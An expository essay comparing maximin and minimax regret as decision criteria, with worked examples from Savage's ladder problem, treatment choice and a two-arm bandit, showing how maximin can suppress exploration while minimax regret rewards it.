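# Minimax regret versus maximin value as criteria for exploring agents

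## The two criteria and a learning problem to test them on

Maximin and minimax regret are rules for choosing an action when its outcome depends on facts that the chooser does not know and cannot credibly assign probabilities to. The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin in publications from 1939 to 1950. An agent that follows it takes the action whose worst possible outcome is best. Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimax regret in 1951. An agent that follows this rule compares how far each action could fall short of the best action for the circumstances, and takes the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

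Both rules compete with the Bayesian approach, in which the agent assigns a probability to every possibility and maximises the average payoff. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, treats the two rules as different readings of one idea, that an action should work uniformly well whatever the truth is. He also warns that people confuse them, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases. When an agent must learn by acting, maximin can keep it on a safe, familiar option forever, while minimax regret usually gives it a reason to try something else.

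### Payoffs and regrets

An *act* is anything the agent could choose, and a *state* is one way the world might be. The agent doesn't know the true state when it chooses. Each act has a *payoff* in each state, a number whose expected value the agent wants to maximize. The theory assumes that the agent can list every possible state. Manski points out that this leaves out possibilities nobody has thought of, which is a significant omission for an agent in an unfamiliar environment.

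*Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) uses an example with three acts and three states. The table gives the payoffs, with regrets in brackets. The *regret* of an act in a state is the best payoff attainable in that state minus the act's own payoff there. In state 2 the best payoff is 30, so act A, which has a payoff of 10, has a regret of 20.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
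|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (0) | 10 (20) | 2 (5) | 2 | 20 |
| B | 1 (9) | 30 (0) | 1 (6) | 1 | 9 |
| C | 4 (6) | 18 (12) | 7 (0) | 4 | 12 |

If the agent must pick one of the three rows, it picks C under maximin, which guarantees 4. Under minimax regret it picks B, which has the lowest guarantee in the table. B is never more than 9 short of the best, while C can be 12 short.

Write u(a, s) for the payoff of act a in state s. The definitions are then:

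Maximin: choose the a that maximises [ min over s of u(a, s) ].

Regret: R(a, s) = [ max over b of u(b, s) ] − u(a, s).

Minimax regret: choose the a that minimises [ max over s of R(a, s) ].

The *maximin value* of a problem is the highest payoff the agent can guarantee. An act's lowest payoff depends on that act alone, whereas its regret also depends on the other available acts, so the two criteria can rank acts in nearly opposite orders. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision criteria, gives an example with four acts in which the act ranked first by maximin is ranked last by minimax regret.

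Savage called the quantity "loss" because he thought "regret" was too emotional a word for a shortfall the agent may never discover. Bonanno takes the emotional reading seriously and considers counting only the shortfalls the agent learns about. If the agent learns only its own payoff, act A becomes the best choice in the table. An agent that chooses A and receives 10 cannot tell state 1 from state 2, so it never knows that B would have yielded 30, and its largest known regret is only 5. Savage's definition counts the missed 20 whether or not the agent learns of it. The difference matters for a learning agent because if it never tries an option, it never finds out what it missed.

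### A bet at even money

An agent can also choose among the plain acts at random, which is called a *mixed act*. Its payoff in a state is the average of the plain acts' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Wald insisted on counting mixed acts among the available ones, and they can raise the worst-case expected payoff. In Bonanno's table, choosing A with probability 3/11 and C with probability 8/11 gives an expected payoff of about 5.6 in the worst state, compared with 4 for C alone.

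Savage illustrated his rule with the choice of whether to accept an even-money bet on some event. With a stake of one unit, betting pays 1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not, while refusing pays 0 either way. If the agent bets with probability p, its expected payoff is p if the event happens and −p if it does not, so the worst case is −p. Under maximin the agent therefore sets p to zero and declines. Its expected regret is 1 − p if the event happens, because betting for certain would have paid 1, and p if it does not. The larger of these is smallest at p = 1/2, so under minimax regret the agent decides by flipping a fair coin, and its expected regret is half a unit either way.

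Manski does the same calculation for a planner who can split a population between two treatments. The average outcome of treatment A lies somewhere between L_A and U_A and that of treatment B between L_B and U_B, with nothing more known and neither treatment sure to be at least as good as the other. A maximin planner gives everybody the treatment with the higher lower bound. Now let a fraction q receive B. The most the planner can lose by underusing B is (1 − q)(U_B − L_A), and the most it can lose by overusing B is q(U_A − L_B). Setting the two equal gives the minimax regret split:

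q = (U_B − L_A) / [ (U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B) ].

If treatment A cures between 40 and 60 percent of patients and treatment B between 20 and 90 percent, minimax regret gives B to five ninths of the patients, while maximin gives it to no one. Under the split, some patients are certain to get the inferior treatment. Manski defends it on the grounds that it limits how large the total mistake can be, whereas giving everyone the same treatment avoids one kind of mistake but does nothing to limit the other.

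Savage did not think the coin flip wise in every case. Writing in the early 1950s, he imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Minimax regret still prescribes a coin flip because it does not use the agent's opinions, though almost anyone would have considered a bet against obsolescence a sound investment. Savage therefore made only a limited case for the rule, finding it acceptable when the smallest achievable maximum regret is small compared with the possible losses under other serious candidates. He thought such problems common because observation so often sacrifices little relative to the stakes, so the appeal of minimax regret depended on learning from the start.

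### Two rules under one name

Wald wrote in terms of losses, so his rule was to minimise the maximum loss, hence "minimax". By loss he meant negative income, so reversing the sign turns the rule into maximin. He modelled the statistician's problem as a game against Nature. He granted that Nature can hardly be said to want the statistician to lose, but argued that someone who doesn't know Nature's choice might reasonably behave as if it did. In a passage that Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) reproduces, Wald claimed only that the rule was "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" for an experimenter without a prior distribution.

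Savage proposed the regret version in a review of Wald's 1950 book, as *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) recounts. Manski's *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) also credits maximin to Wald and minimax regret to Savage, and calls maximin intentionally ultra-conservative. Savage claimed little originality. He had thought the idea was Wald's until Wald told him in conversation that it was not, though he was tentatively sympathetic to it. As far as Savage knew, Wald never mentioned the regret version in print before he died in December 1950. Savage came to think the negative-income version was untenable, because under it a person who suspects that a ladder is defective will throw it away whatever the tests show.

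Savage kept calling his version "the minimax rule", so readers of the older literature have to check which quantity's maximum an author is minimising. His mistake about Wald's intentions is easy to understand, because the two versions agree in the problems Wald considered typical. If the best attainable payoff is the same number K in every state, the regret of act a in state s is K − u(a, s), and the largest regret of a is K minus its smallest payoff. An act that maximises the smallest payoff therefore also minimises the largest regret.

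The even-money bet shows this if the agent can also bet against the event. The best attainable payoff is then 1 whether or not the event happens, and declining to bet satisfies both rules. In the original bet, the best attainable payoff was 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and the rules gave different results.

### A whole policy as one act

In another of Savage's puzzles, the agent can make an observation before it decides. There are three numbered coins, either two pennies and a dime or a penny and two dimes. The agent must guess whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime, and it loses 8 if it guesses wrong. Before guessing, it may pay 1 to look at one coin. Whatever it does, it also owes a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and collects a bonus of 20 if the odd coin is a dime.

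Looking and then guessing can be treated as one decision instead of two: "look at a coin picked at random, then guess the opposite of what it turns out to be." This is a *policy*, a plan that specifies what to do after every possible history of observations. Savage treated any chain of decisions as a single choice among such plans, made in advance. The agent loses no flexibility, because the plan already includes a response to everything the agent might see.

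The policy just described goes wrong only when the agent looks at the odd coin, which happens with probability 1/3. Its regret is therefore 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, in every state. Without looking, the best the agent can do is guess at random with equal probabilities, for a regret of 4, so minimax regret narrowly favors looking. The tax and the bonus cancel out of the regret because the agent's choices don't affect them, but they do affect the worst payoff. In the states with a bonus, the agent gets at least 11 whatever it does. A maximin agent therefore need only consider the states with a tax, and its best policy for those is to guess "penny" without looking.

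Wald's general theory has the same structure. He called a mapping from data to actions a statistical decision function, and he judged it in each state by its average result over all possible samples. To extend either rule from acts to policies, one replaces the act's payoff with the policy's expected payoff. A maximin agent then guards against the worst state, but averages over chance events within each state.

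Savage admitted that nobody could plan a whole life this way, or even a game of chess. In practice people isolate a problem small enough for the method, and he knew of no exact principle for choosing one.

### Sets of probabilities

An agent may know something about which state obtains but too little to choose a single probability distribution. A *credal set* is a set of distributions, all of which the agent treats as possible. *Maxmin expected utility*, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised in 1989, extends Wald's rule to this case. The agent computes each act's expected utility under every distribution in the set and picks the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. This is ordinary Bayesian choice if the set contains one distribution, and maximin if it contains every distribution over the states, since an act's expected utility cannot fall below its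 smallest payoff. The corresponding rule for regret minimises the largest expected regret over the set.

*Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (2022) gives a small numerical example of minimax regret. A risky act pays 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, and a sure act always pays 2/3. If the good state could have any probability from 0 to 1, the largest expected regret is 2/3 for the risky act and 1/3 for the sure one, so the agent takes the sure act. If evidence then shows that the good state's probability is at least 3/5, the largest expected regret of the risky act falls to 2/5 × 2/3 = 4/15, which is less than 1/3, and the agent switches. Under maxmin expected utility, the agent would have kept the sure act, because the risky act's expected payoff could still be as low as 3/5. That choice is right only if the true probability is no higher than 2/3.

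### Bandit problems and a two-arm example

In all these cases the evidence either arrives from outside or costs a fixed fee. An agent that learns by acting gives up payoffs to get evidence. The standard model of this is the *bandit problem*, named after "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, the *arms*, and in each round picks one and collects its payoff, without seeing what the others would have paid. The number of rounds is the *horizon*, T. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) write in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that Thompson first studied such problems with clinical trials in mind, and that Robbins's 1952 formulation built on Wald's work. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, mention news recommendation, dynamic pricing and ad placement among the current uses.

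*Exploration* means choosing an arm partly to gain information. According to the textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), exploration is difficult because the learner's decisions determine which rewards it observes, so collecting information competes with collecting reward.

In the basic version, each arm has a fixed average payoff that the agent does not know. The regret of a policy is T times the average payoff of the best arm, minus the policy's expected total payoff. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi rewrite this as a sum over the inferior arms, where each term is the gap between that arm's average payoff and the best average, multiplied by the expected number of times the policy chooses that arm. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) defines worst-case regret as the maximum regret over all the problems the agent might face.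 A policy that minimizes worst-case regret is a minimax regret policy in Savage's sense, with each possible set of arms as a state. In a harsher version, an adversary sets the payoffs round by round, and computer scientists devised an algorithm called EXP3 for this case.

A two-armed bandit is enough to compare the rules. The agent plays T = 100 rounds. One arm, the *safe arm*, pays 0.5 every round, and the agent knows this in advance. The other arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise nothing. That probability is 0.2 in the bad state and 0.8 in the good state, and the agent does not know which state it is in and has no reliable odds for either. Playing only the safe arm earns 50 in both states, while playing only the unknown arm earns an average of 20 in the bad state and 80 in the good one. The best attainable average total is therefore 50 in the bad state and 80 in the good one.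 Because these totals differ, the two rules can favor different choices.

With only one round to play, this would be a smaller version of Savage's bet. Compared with the safe arm, the unknown arm gains or loses 0.3 on average, so a maximin agent would decline it and a minimax regret agent would flip a coin. With a hundred rounds, the agent has many more policies to choose from. For example, it could try the unknown arm ten times, keep it if it has paid at least five times, and otherwise return to the safe arm for the remaining ninety rounds. Every round on the wrong arm adds 0.3 to the regret, whichever arm that is. Playing the safe arm gives no information about the unknown one, so the agent can find out which state it is in only by giving up the sure 0.5 for at least a few rounds.

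## How maximin leads an agent to ignore evidence

In Savage's ladder problem, an agent about to climb a ladder realizes that it may be defective, and evidence about its condition is free. Throwing the ladder away and buying a new one has a payoff of −1 whether or not the old one is defective. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective, because the agent then gets hurt. The lowest payoff is −1 for replacing the ladder and −10 for using it, so a maximin agent replaces it. This choice is easy to defend when the agent has no evidence.

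Suppose the agent can now test the ladder without reducing its payoff, and that the test passes 99 percent of sound ladders and 1 percent of defective ones. The obvious policy is to use the ladder if it passes and replace it if it fails. For a sound ladder this has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98, and for a defective one 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09. The worst case is −1.09, which is below the −1 that the agent can guarantee by ignoring the test and replacing the ladder. A maximin agent therefore replaces the ladder even if it passes. Compared with following the test, this lowers its expected payoff by 1.98 if the ladder is sound and raises it by 0.09 if the ladder is defective.

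A more reliable test hardly changes the maximin choice. If the ladder is defective and the agent ends up using it with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is −1 − 9q, which is at most −1 whatever the agent has observed. Savage concluded that replacing the ladder is the only maximin choice, however relevant the observation. This is true of any test that might pass a defective ladder. If the test never passes one, q is zero and following the test also guarantees −1, so the two policies tie and maximin gives the agent no reason to prefer the one that uses the evidence.

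A Bayesian agent follows the 99 percent test if it puts the probability of a defect between about 0.2 and 96 percent, and a minimax regret agent follows it almost every time.

### Why the data drop out

The ladder argument assumes only that some safe option yields at least v in every state, and that in at least one state no available act yields more than v. In that state, no policy can have an expected payoff above v, because a policy only chooses among the available acts and data cannot add a better one. So v is the most that any policy can guarantee. Always taking the safe option guarantees v, so this *no-data rule*, which makes the same choice whatever the evidence shows, is maximin optimal regardless of how much data the agent has or how good the data is.

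Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a more general version. A planner sees normally distributed data and then assigns some fraction of a population, from none to all, to a new treatment. The rest stay with the status quo. Write W0(s) for welfare in state s if everyone stays with the status quo and W1(s) for welfare if everyone gets the new treatment. The theorem requires at least one state in which the new treatment is no better, and this condition:

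min of W0(s) over all states = min of W0(s) over the states where W1(s) ≤ W0(s).

Suppose the status quo's lowest welfare across all states equals its lowest welfare across the states where the new treatment is no better. Then never assigning the new treatment, whatever the data show, is maximin optimal, and the maximin value is the status quo's lowest welfare. To see why, let W0(s) be the status quo's welfare in state s. In a state where the new treatment is no better, any decision rule achieves at most W0(s), so no rule can guarantee more than the minimum of W0(s) across those states. Never assigning the new treatment guarantees the minimum of W0(s) across all states, and the two minimums are equal by assumption. (If a minimum does not exist, the greatest lower bound replaces it.)

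Manski showed a similar result in 2004 for a planner testing an innovation. In his version the welfare of the status quo does not vary with the state, so the condition holds automatically. The newer theorem also covers a status quo whose results are uncertain. Montiel Olea and colleagues apply it to a planner who must decide whether to adopt a program in one country, using estimates of its effect in others. The planner assumes the effect cannot differ too much between countries with similar characteristics. Even so, a maximin planner never adopts the program, however large the estimated benefits elsewhere.

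Whether a maximin agent pays for evidence can depend on side payments it cannot influence, as Savage's three-coin example shows. Without the tax and the bonus, the agent's worst expected payoff is about −3.67 if it looks at a random coin before guessing and −4 if it guesses at random without looking, so it chooses to look. With them, it stops looking, because no strategy can beat −10 in the taxed states, and always guessing "penny" yields −10 there and more everywhere else. The coins and the price of looking are the same in both versions.

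Montiel Olea and colleagues trace the complaint to Savage and call it "ultrapessimism". They also note a dispute, discussed in the next section, over whether minimax regret is prone to the same fault.

### The maximin policy for the two-arm bandit

The two-arm bandit satisfies both premises. The safe arm earns 50 over a hundred rounds in either state, and in the bad state no strategy earns more on average. Always playing the safe arm is therefore maximin optimal.

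Here there is no tie, because any chance of trying the unknown arm lowers the guarantee below 50. Until the agent first tries that arm, its observations are the same in both states, so its probability q of ever trying the arm is also the same in both. In the bad state, each trial lowers the expected total by 0.3 on average, so the expected total is at most 50 − 0.3q.

The table compares three policies. The second is the ten-round trial from the previous section, which keeps the unknown arm if it has succeeded at least five times. The third starts with the unknown arm and switches permanently to the safe one as soon as failures outnumber successes.

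| Policy | Expected total in the bad state | Expected total in the good state |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safe arm | 50 | 50 |
| Ten-round trial | 46.1 | 79.8 |
| Unknown arm until failures outnumber successes | 49.5 | 72.6 |

A maximin agent rejects the third policy even though it risks very little. In the bad state, an agent following it usually gives up after a round or two and loses half a unit on average. In the good state, it gains more than 22.

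The maximin agent would still refuse the trial with a longer horizon. Over a million rounds, the third policy would still lose about half a unit in the bad state and would gain about 225,000 in the good one. But the guarantee depends only on the bad state, where nothing the agent learns can make up for the loss from the trial.

### Free evidence and evidence that costs payoff

In the ladder case, the agent ignores evidence it has, while in the bandit it never gets any evidence because it will not give anything up to obtain it. Both behaviors follow from the same theorem, but their effects over time differ.

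Suppose the agent in the bandit could see, without giving up any reward, what the unknown arm would have yielded in each round. Its maximin policy would still be to play the safe arm throughout, since no finite run of successes rules out the bad state. After fifty rounds, however, the record of these outcomes would leave little doubt about which state was true, and a person supervising the agent could read it and remove the bad state from the list of possibilities.

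Without the free view, the agent learns nothing from ninety-nine rounds on the safe arm. If it then reconsiders its policy, it faces the same problem with a shorter horizon and makes the same choice. It gets no evidence against the bad state, even if that state was never a serious possibility.

Evidence helps a maximin agent if it rules out possibilities before the agent chooses. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025), a paper in economic theory, ranks experiments by their value to such an agent. The agent observes the whole distribution of an experiment's results, not a single draw, and uses it to rule out probability distributions. An experiment is valuable if it rules out the distributions that would have determined the worst case. In the bandit, the whole distribution of the unknown arm's payoffs would reveal its success rate and therefore the state. A real agent has only a finite record, so someone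 must decide how improbable a state must become before the agent can rule it out, and maximin provides no standard for this.

### Ties, and behavior after good news

When several policies share the best guarantee, the agent needs another rule to choose among them. The usual rule is to discard any *inadmissible* policy, meaning that another does at least as well in every state and better in some. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, explain why maximin alone does not rule out such policies. A tied policy can be worse than another only in states that do not affect the worst case, so comparing worst cases does not reveal the difference.

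With the perfect ladder test, checking for admissibility solves the problem. Following the test and always replacing the ladder both yield −1 if the ladder is defective, but following the test is better if the ladder is sound. In other problems the check rules nothing out. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that every decision rule is admissible in their setting if, for some range of states, even unlimited data would not reveal which treatment is better. They also point out that if both treatments could turn out arbitrarily badly, typically every rule is maximin optimal. Maximin then gives a planner no guidance, even with excellent data.

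Ties also arise partway through a policy. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, studies these in *subagent perfect minimax* with a two-step example. In the first step, the agent receives a dollar with an unknown probability p between 0 and 1. In the second, it can take another dollar or take nothing. Always taking the dollar has an expected total of 1 + p, so it guarantees 1. An agent that takes the second dollar only if the first step paid nothing ends up with exactly one dollar whatever p is, so it also guarantees 1. Maximin therefore allows an agent to turn down the second dollar after receiving the first, because in the worst case, p = 0, it never receives the first.

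Kosoy's remedy is to treat every possible history as having at least a tiny probability. If p cannot be lower than some small ε, always taking the dollar guarantees 1 + ε and becomes the only maximin policy. The general construction has three steps:

1. Take a finite list of histories and keep only the environments in which each observation on the list has at least a small probability, given what came before it.
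2. Find a maximin policy for the remaining environments and follow it to its limit as the small probabilities shrink to zero.
3. Extend the list until it covers every possible history, and take the limit again.

The result is a *subagent perfect* policy. Kosoy states that such a policy always exists and is also maximin for the original problem. If the set of environments splits at some history into one set for what follows it and another for everything else, the part of the policy after that history is maximin for the first set. The agent then behaves sensibly after good news, to the extent that maximin allows.

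This refinement gives the right answer for the perfect ladder test. If every probability of a defect is possible but the ladder must pass with probability at least ε, following the test guarantees −1 + 2ε, which is better than −1. But the refinement cannot make the agent follow an imperfect test or try the unknown arm, because it only selects among policies that already have the best guarantee, and neither of those policies has it.

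### Bandits with several priors

So far, the bandit agent has allowed for the possibility that the bad state is certain. With a credal set, it can instead rule out the most extreme probabilities. Economists call uncertainty in which no single distribution is justified *ambiguity*, and they call an agent that dislikes it *ambiguity averse*. An agent that maximizes its lowest expected payoff over the credal set is one example.

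Let g be the probability of the good state, and suppose the agent knows only that g is at least g_min. Every policy earns at least 50 in the good state and at most 50 in the bad one, so its expected total is lowest at g_min. The maximin agent therefore behaves like a Bayesian whose prior for the good state is g_min. It never explores if g_min is 0, or anywhere below 1/101, because a trial loses at least 0.3 in the bad state and can gain at most 30 in the good one. Playing the unknown arm until failures outnumber successes beats the safe arm once g_min exceeds about 2.2 percent.

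A small positive lower bound is thus enough to end the freeze in this example, and an even smaller one would be enough with more rounds to play. Excluding the distribution in which the bad state is certain greatly changes what the agent does.

Li (2019), in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, studies this kind of agent in general. For a Bayesian who discounts future payoffs, the classic solution assigns each arm a *Gittins index*, the sure payoff per round that would make the agent indifferent between accepting it and trying the arm with the freedom to quit later. If the arms are independent, the agent does best by always playing the arm with the highest index. Li extends both the index and this theorem to agents with several priors.

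The extended index is at most the lowest index that any single prior in the set would assign, and it can be strictly lower. An ambiguity-averse agent is therefore never more willing to try an arm than a Bayesian with the most pessimistic prior in the set, and it may be less willing. In the two-arm example, a prior that puts probability 1 on the bad state assigns the unknown arm an index of 0.2. If the set includes that prior, the agent never explores, because the safe arm yields 0.5.

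Li also finds that an agent has less incentive to try an arm when that arm is more ambiguous, and more incentive when the other arms are more ambiguous. An agent with no familiar option may therefore explore when an agent with one would not. Li suggests that ambiguity might explain why people try too few new technologies and consumer products.

### A threshold that rises with ambiguity aversion

In *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, Pourbabaee (2021) calculates how much ambiguity aversion reduces exploration. A safe arm pays at a known rate r. A risky arm pays at an average rate of either θ_L or θ_H, plus random noise, and r lies between these two rates. The agent has a single prior over the two rates but doubts its model of the noise. It plans as though an opponent could shift the noise against it, with the opponent incurring a penalty that grows with the size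 of the shift. A parameter α sets the penalty, and a small α means strong ambiguity aversion.

Playing the uncertain arm then has an extra cost per unit of time, equal to σ²δ / 2α, where σ measures the noise and δ is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. The cost is the same whatever the agent believes about the arm. Define

η = [ r − θ_L + σ²δ / 2α ] / (θ_H − θ_L).

This is the probability of the high rate at which the arm's average payoff, less the ambiguity cost, equals r. If η is below 1, the agent plays the uncertain arm while its probability for the high rate stays above

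p* = (λ − 1)η / (λ − η), where λ = ½ [ 1 + √(1 + 8δσ² / (θ_H − θ_L)²) ].

The threshold p* is lower than η because playing the arm also yields information. (Pourbabaee describes η as a lower bound on the threshold, but it is an upper bound according to the formula.) If η is above 1, the agent never tries the arm, even if it is nearly certain that the arm has the high rate.

In one of Pourbabaee's illustrations, with r = 0.2, θ_L = 0, θ_H = 1, δ = 0.9 and σ = 0.4, an agent without ambiguity aversion explores as long as its probability for the high rate is above about 4.5 percent. At α = 0.14 the threshold rises to about 32 percent. Once α falls below 0.09, η passes 1 and the agent stops exploring altogether. Only α changes across these cases, and the agent's prior for the arm's quality never becomes extreme.

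The freeze also sustains itself in this model. Once the agent switches to the safe arm, it receives no further information about the uncertain arm and never switches back. Pourbabaee then adds an expert who provides a free, noisy signal of the uncertain arm's rate. This raises the threshold, in the same illustration from about 32 to about 64 percent. The agent explores less because it can now learn while it waits on the safe arm, and switch back if the news is good.

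### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson (2012) tested whether people undervalue exploration because they are ambiguity averse. Participants faced six two-armed bandits. For each one, Anderson elicited a Gittins index and the amount the participant would pay to learn the true average payoff. If people are ambiguity averse, their indexes should be below the optimal level, but they should pay more than the optimal amount to learn the true average, because learning it removes the ambiguity. The results matched both predictions.

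In the two-arm example, a strict maximin agent would pay nothing to learn the state, because in the bad state the information cannot raise its total above 50 and the fee would lower it. Anderson's participants disliked learning by trial but were eager to be told the answer. Their behavior fits an agent with a moderate range of priors better than one that considers every probability possible.

Other people seem less eager for information. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2017) cites a 2013 experiment by Trautmann and Zeckhauser in which some participants neglected chances to learn about an ambiguous urn, even at no visible cost. Epstein and Ji's model may explain this, since learning in it can require mental effort as well as money.

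### When observation costs something

In that model, an agent can bet on a ball drawn from either of two urns. One urn is half red and half blue. In the other, the proportion of red is either 1/2 + a or 1/2 − a, where a is known. The agent's probability for the higher proportion ranges from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2, so ε measures the ambiguity. Before betting, the agent can watch a noisy signal of the proportion for as long as it likes, at a cost of c per unit of time.

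Epstein and Ji prove that if ε reaches a certain cutoff, the agent bets on the known urn without learning anything. Below the cutoff it always learns something, and greater ambiguity makes it watch for longer. The agent does this because it evaluates the signal under whichever prior makes it least informative. As ambiguity grows, a short observation becomes less likely to change the bet, so only a long one is useful, and eventually even a long one is not worth its cost.

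With c = 0.01, a = 1/8 and noise of standard size, the cutoff is only 0.0488. An agent whose probabilities range from 47.5 to 52.5 percent therefore refuses to learn, while one whose probabilities range from 48 to 52 percent does not. Even an agent without an extreme prior can refuse to learn at all if the cost of observation is high relative to what the agent could gain from it. As that cost approaches zero, the cutoff approaches 1, and only an agent whose probabilities range from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent still refuses.

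Epstein and Ji also apply the model to a statistician deciding between two hypotheses. If every Bayesian with a prior in the set would stop collecting data and accept the same hypothesis, the cautious statistician should do so too. But the statistician may be right to stop even when all of those Bayesians would continue. Considering each prior separately can therefore exaggerate how much further evidence is worth to a maximin agent.

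### How ambiguity can prolong learning

An ambiguity-averse agent can also learn for too long. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) considers someone like the head of a biotech company who must eventually approve a drug or abandon it. Research costs money while it continues. Conclusive proof arrives only if the drug works, and at a random time. A Bayesian abandons the drug after going long enough without proof.

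The ambiguity-averse manager has a range of priors and updates each by Bayes's rule. Early in the search, the worst case is that the drug probably does not work and the money is being wasted. Close to the planned stopping point, when the manager is about to abandon the drug, the worst case is that it works after all. Under that worst case, more research looks worthwhile, so the manager continues well past the point where a Bayesian would have given up.

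A manager who foresees this has a reason to prevent it. Auster and colleagues show that if ambiguity is large enough, the manager may stop at random while still quite uncertain, often well before a Bayesian would. Randomizing limits both the loss from continuing if the drug does not work and the loss from stopping if it does. With more ambiguity, the manager hedges more against both losses, so the length of the search becomes more variable and depends less on whether the drug is likely to work.

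High costs can still prevent research entirely. If the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the manager does no research once its cost per unit of time reaches half the rate at which proof would arrive. The limit is the same for a Bayesian, so ambiguity does not cause the manager's refusal.

Unlike the bandit agent, the manager has no safe choice. Approving is wrong in one state and abandoning is wrong in the other, so the worst case depends on what the manager is about to do. Auster and colleagues note that if one state were worse whatever the agent did, the agent would be indistinguishable from a Bayesian with the most pessimistic prior in the set. This is true of the two-arm bandit, where the worst case is the lowest probability of the good state, both before the first round and after every observation. The agent is therefore never mainly concerned with missing a good arm.

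## Why minimax regret makes exploration pay, and where it does not

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) proposed judging the ladder choices by their shortfalls instead of their payoffs. If the ladder is defective, replacing it is best and has a regret of 0, while using it has a regret of 9 because its payoff is −10 instead of −1. If the ladder is sound, using it has a regret of 0 and replacing it has a regret of 2. A maximin agent could disregard the sound state because replacing the ladder was never worse there than in the defective state. A minimax regret agent has to consider both states because throwing away a good ladder now counts as a mistake.

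### The ladder in regrets

Suppose first that the agent has no evidence and uses the ladder with probability p. Its expected regret is 9p if the ladder is defective and 2(1 − p) if it is sound. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 2/11, where both are 18/11, or about 1.64.

Now give the agent a free test that is right 90 percent of the time. If it simply follows the test, its regret is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for a defective ladder and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for a sound one. It can do better by being more careful after a pass. If it uses a ladder that passes with probability a, and always replaces one that fails, its regrets are

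defective: 0.9a, and sound: 2(1 − 0.9a).

These are equal at a = 20/27, where both are 2/3, so the test cuts the largest regret by more than half. For a test that is right with probability r ≥ 1/2, the same calculation gives a largest regret of 18(1 − r) / (9 − 7r), which falls steadily as the test improves and reaches zero when the test is perfect. A fee for the test raises the regret by the same amount in both states, so always buying the 90 percent test is better than doing without it at any fee below about 0.97.

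In this solution, the agent throws away about a quarter of the ladders that pass the test, as a Bayesian might who thought beforehand that the ladder was defective with probability 2/3. Without the test, the agent's choice would suit a Bayesian who put that probability at 2/11, and with a 99 percent test, at about 96 percent. These are the probabilities that make the agent's problem hardest, given the evidence it will have. They can't be read as the agent's opinion, because a test's accuracy is not evidence of the ladder's condition.

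Exploration can also lower regret without changing anyone's mind. Savage imagined Peter and Paul, who must place a joint bet on which side won a large vote. Peter is certain that 55 percent voted in favor, and Paul is certain that 55 percent voted against. If they agree in advance to back whichever side leads in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each believes the probability of losing the bet is about 0.0008, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip. Both therefore have good reason to want the sample, even though it won't persuade either of them.

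### The two-arm bandit

In the bandit, the agent gives up payoff to gather evidence. Playing only the safe arm for a hundred rounds gives a regret of 0 in the bad state and 30 in the good state. The table compares this policy with three that explore.

| Policy | Regret in the bad state | Regret in the good state | Guaranteed expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safe arm | 0 | 30 | 50 |
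| Unknown arm until failures lead by one | 0.5 | 7.4 | 49.5 |
| Seven trials, keep after four or more successes | 3.0 | 0.9 | 47.0 |
| Unknown arm until failures lead by three | 1.5 | 0.4 | 48.5 |

In the bad state, the seven trials add 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 to the agent's regret. There is also a 3.3 percent chance that four or more trials succeed by luck, which would leave the agent on the wrong arm for the other 93 rounds. This risk adds about 0.9 on average. In the good state, the trials add no regret, and an equally likely run of bad luck adds the same 0.9. Exploring reduces the largest regret from 30 to about 3.0 but lowers the agent's guarantee by 3 units.

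The last policy is better on both counts because it stops early when the results are poor. If the agent chooses randomly between stopping at a lead of two and a lead of three, with roughly equal probabilities, its largest regret falls further, to about 1.2.

This shows that the minimax regret agent must explore. If x is the probability that it never tries the unknown arm, its regret in the good state is at least 30x, because it earns only 50 when it never tries that arm. Since the agent can keep its largest regret to 1.2, x can be at most about 4 percent. With only one round to play, the same agent would try the unknown arm with probability one half.

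### Longer horizons

If the agent never explores, its regret in the good state is 0.3T, which grows in proportion to the horizon. The regret from learning grows much more slowly. Suppose the agent plays the unknown arm until failures outnumber successes by d, then abandons it. In the bad state, this lead grows by 0.6 per trial on average, so the agent needs about d/0.6 trials and incurs a total regret of d/2. In the good state, the probability that failures ever lead by d is 1/4^d, and abandoning the arm then adds at most 0.3T of regret. Raising d by one adds 0.5 to the regret in the bad state and divides the bound on expected regret in the good state by four.

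Over a million rounds, d = 9 gives regrets of about 4.5 and 1.1, while always playing the safe arm gives a regret of 300,000. The agent's guarantee falls from 500,000 to about 499,995. This example easily meets Savage's condition for accepting the rule, which is that the smallest achievable maximum regret be small relative to the stakes.

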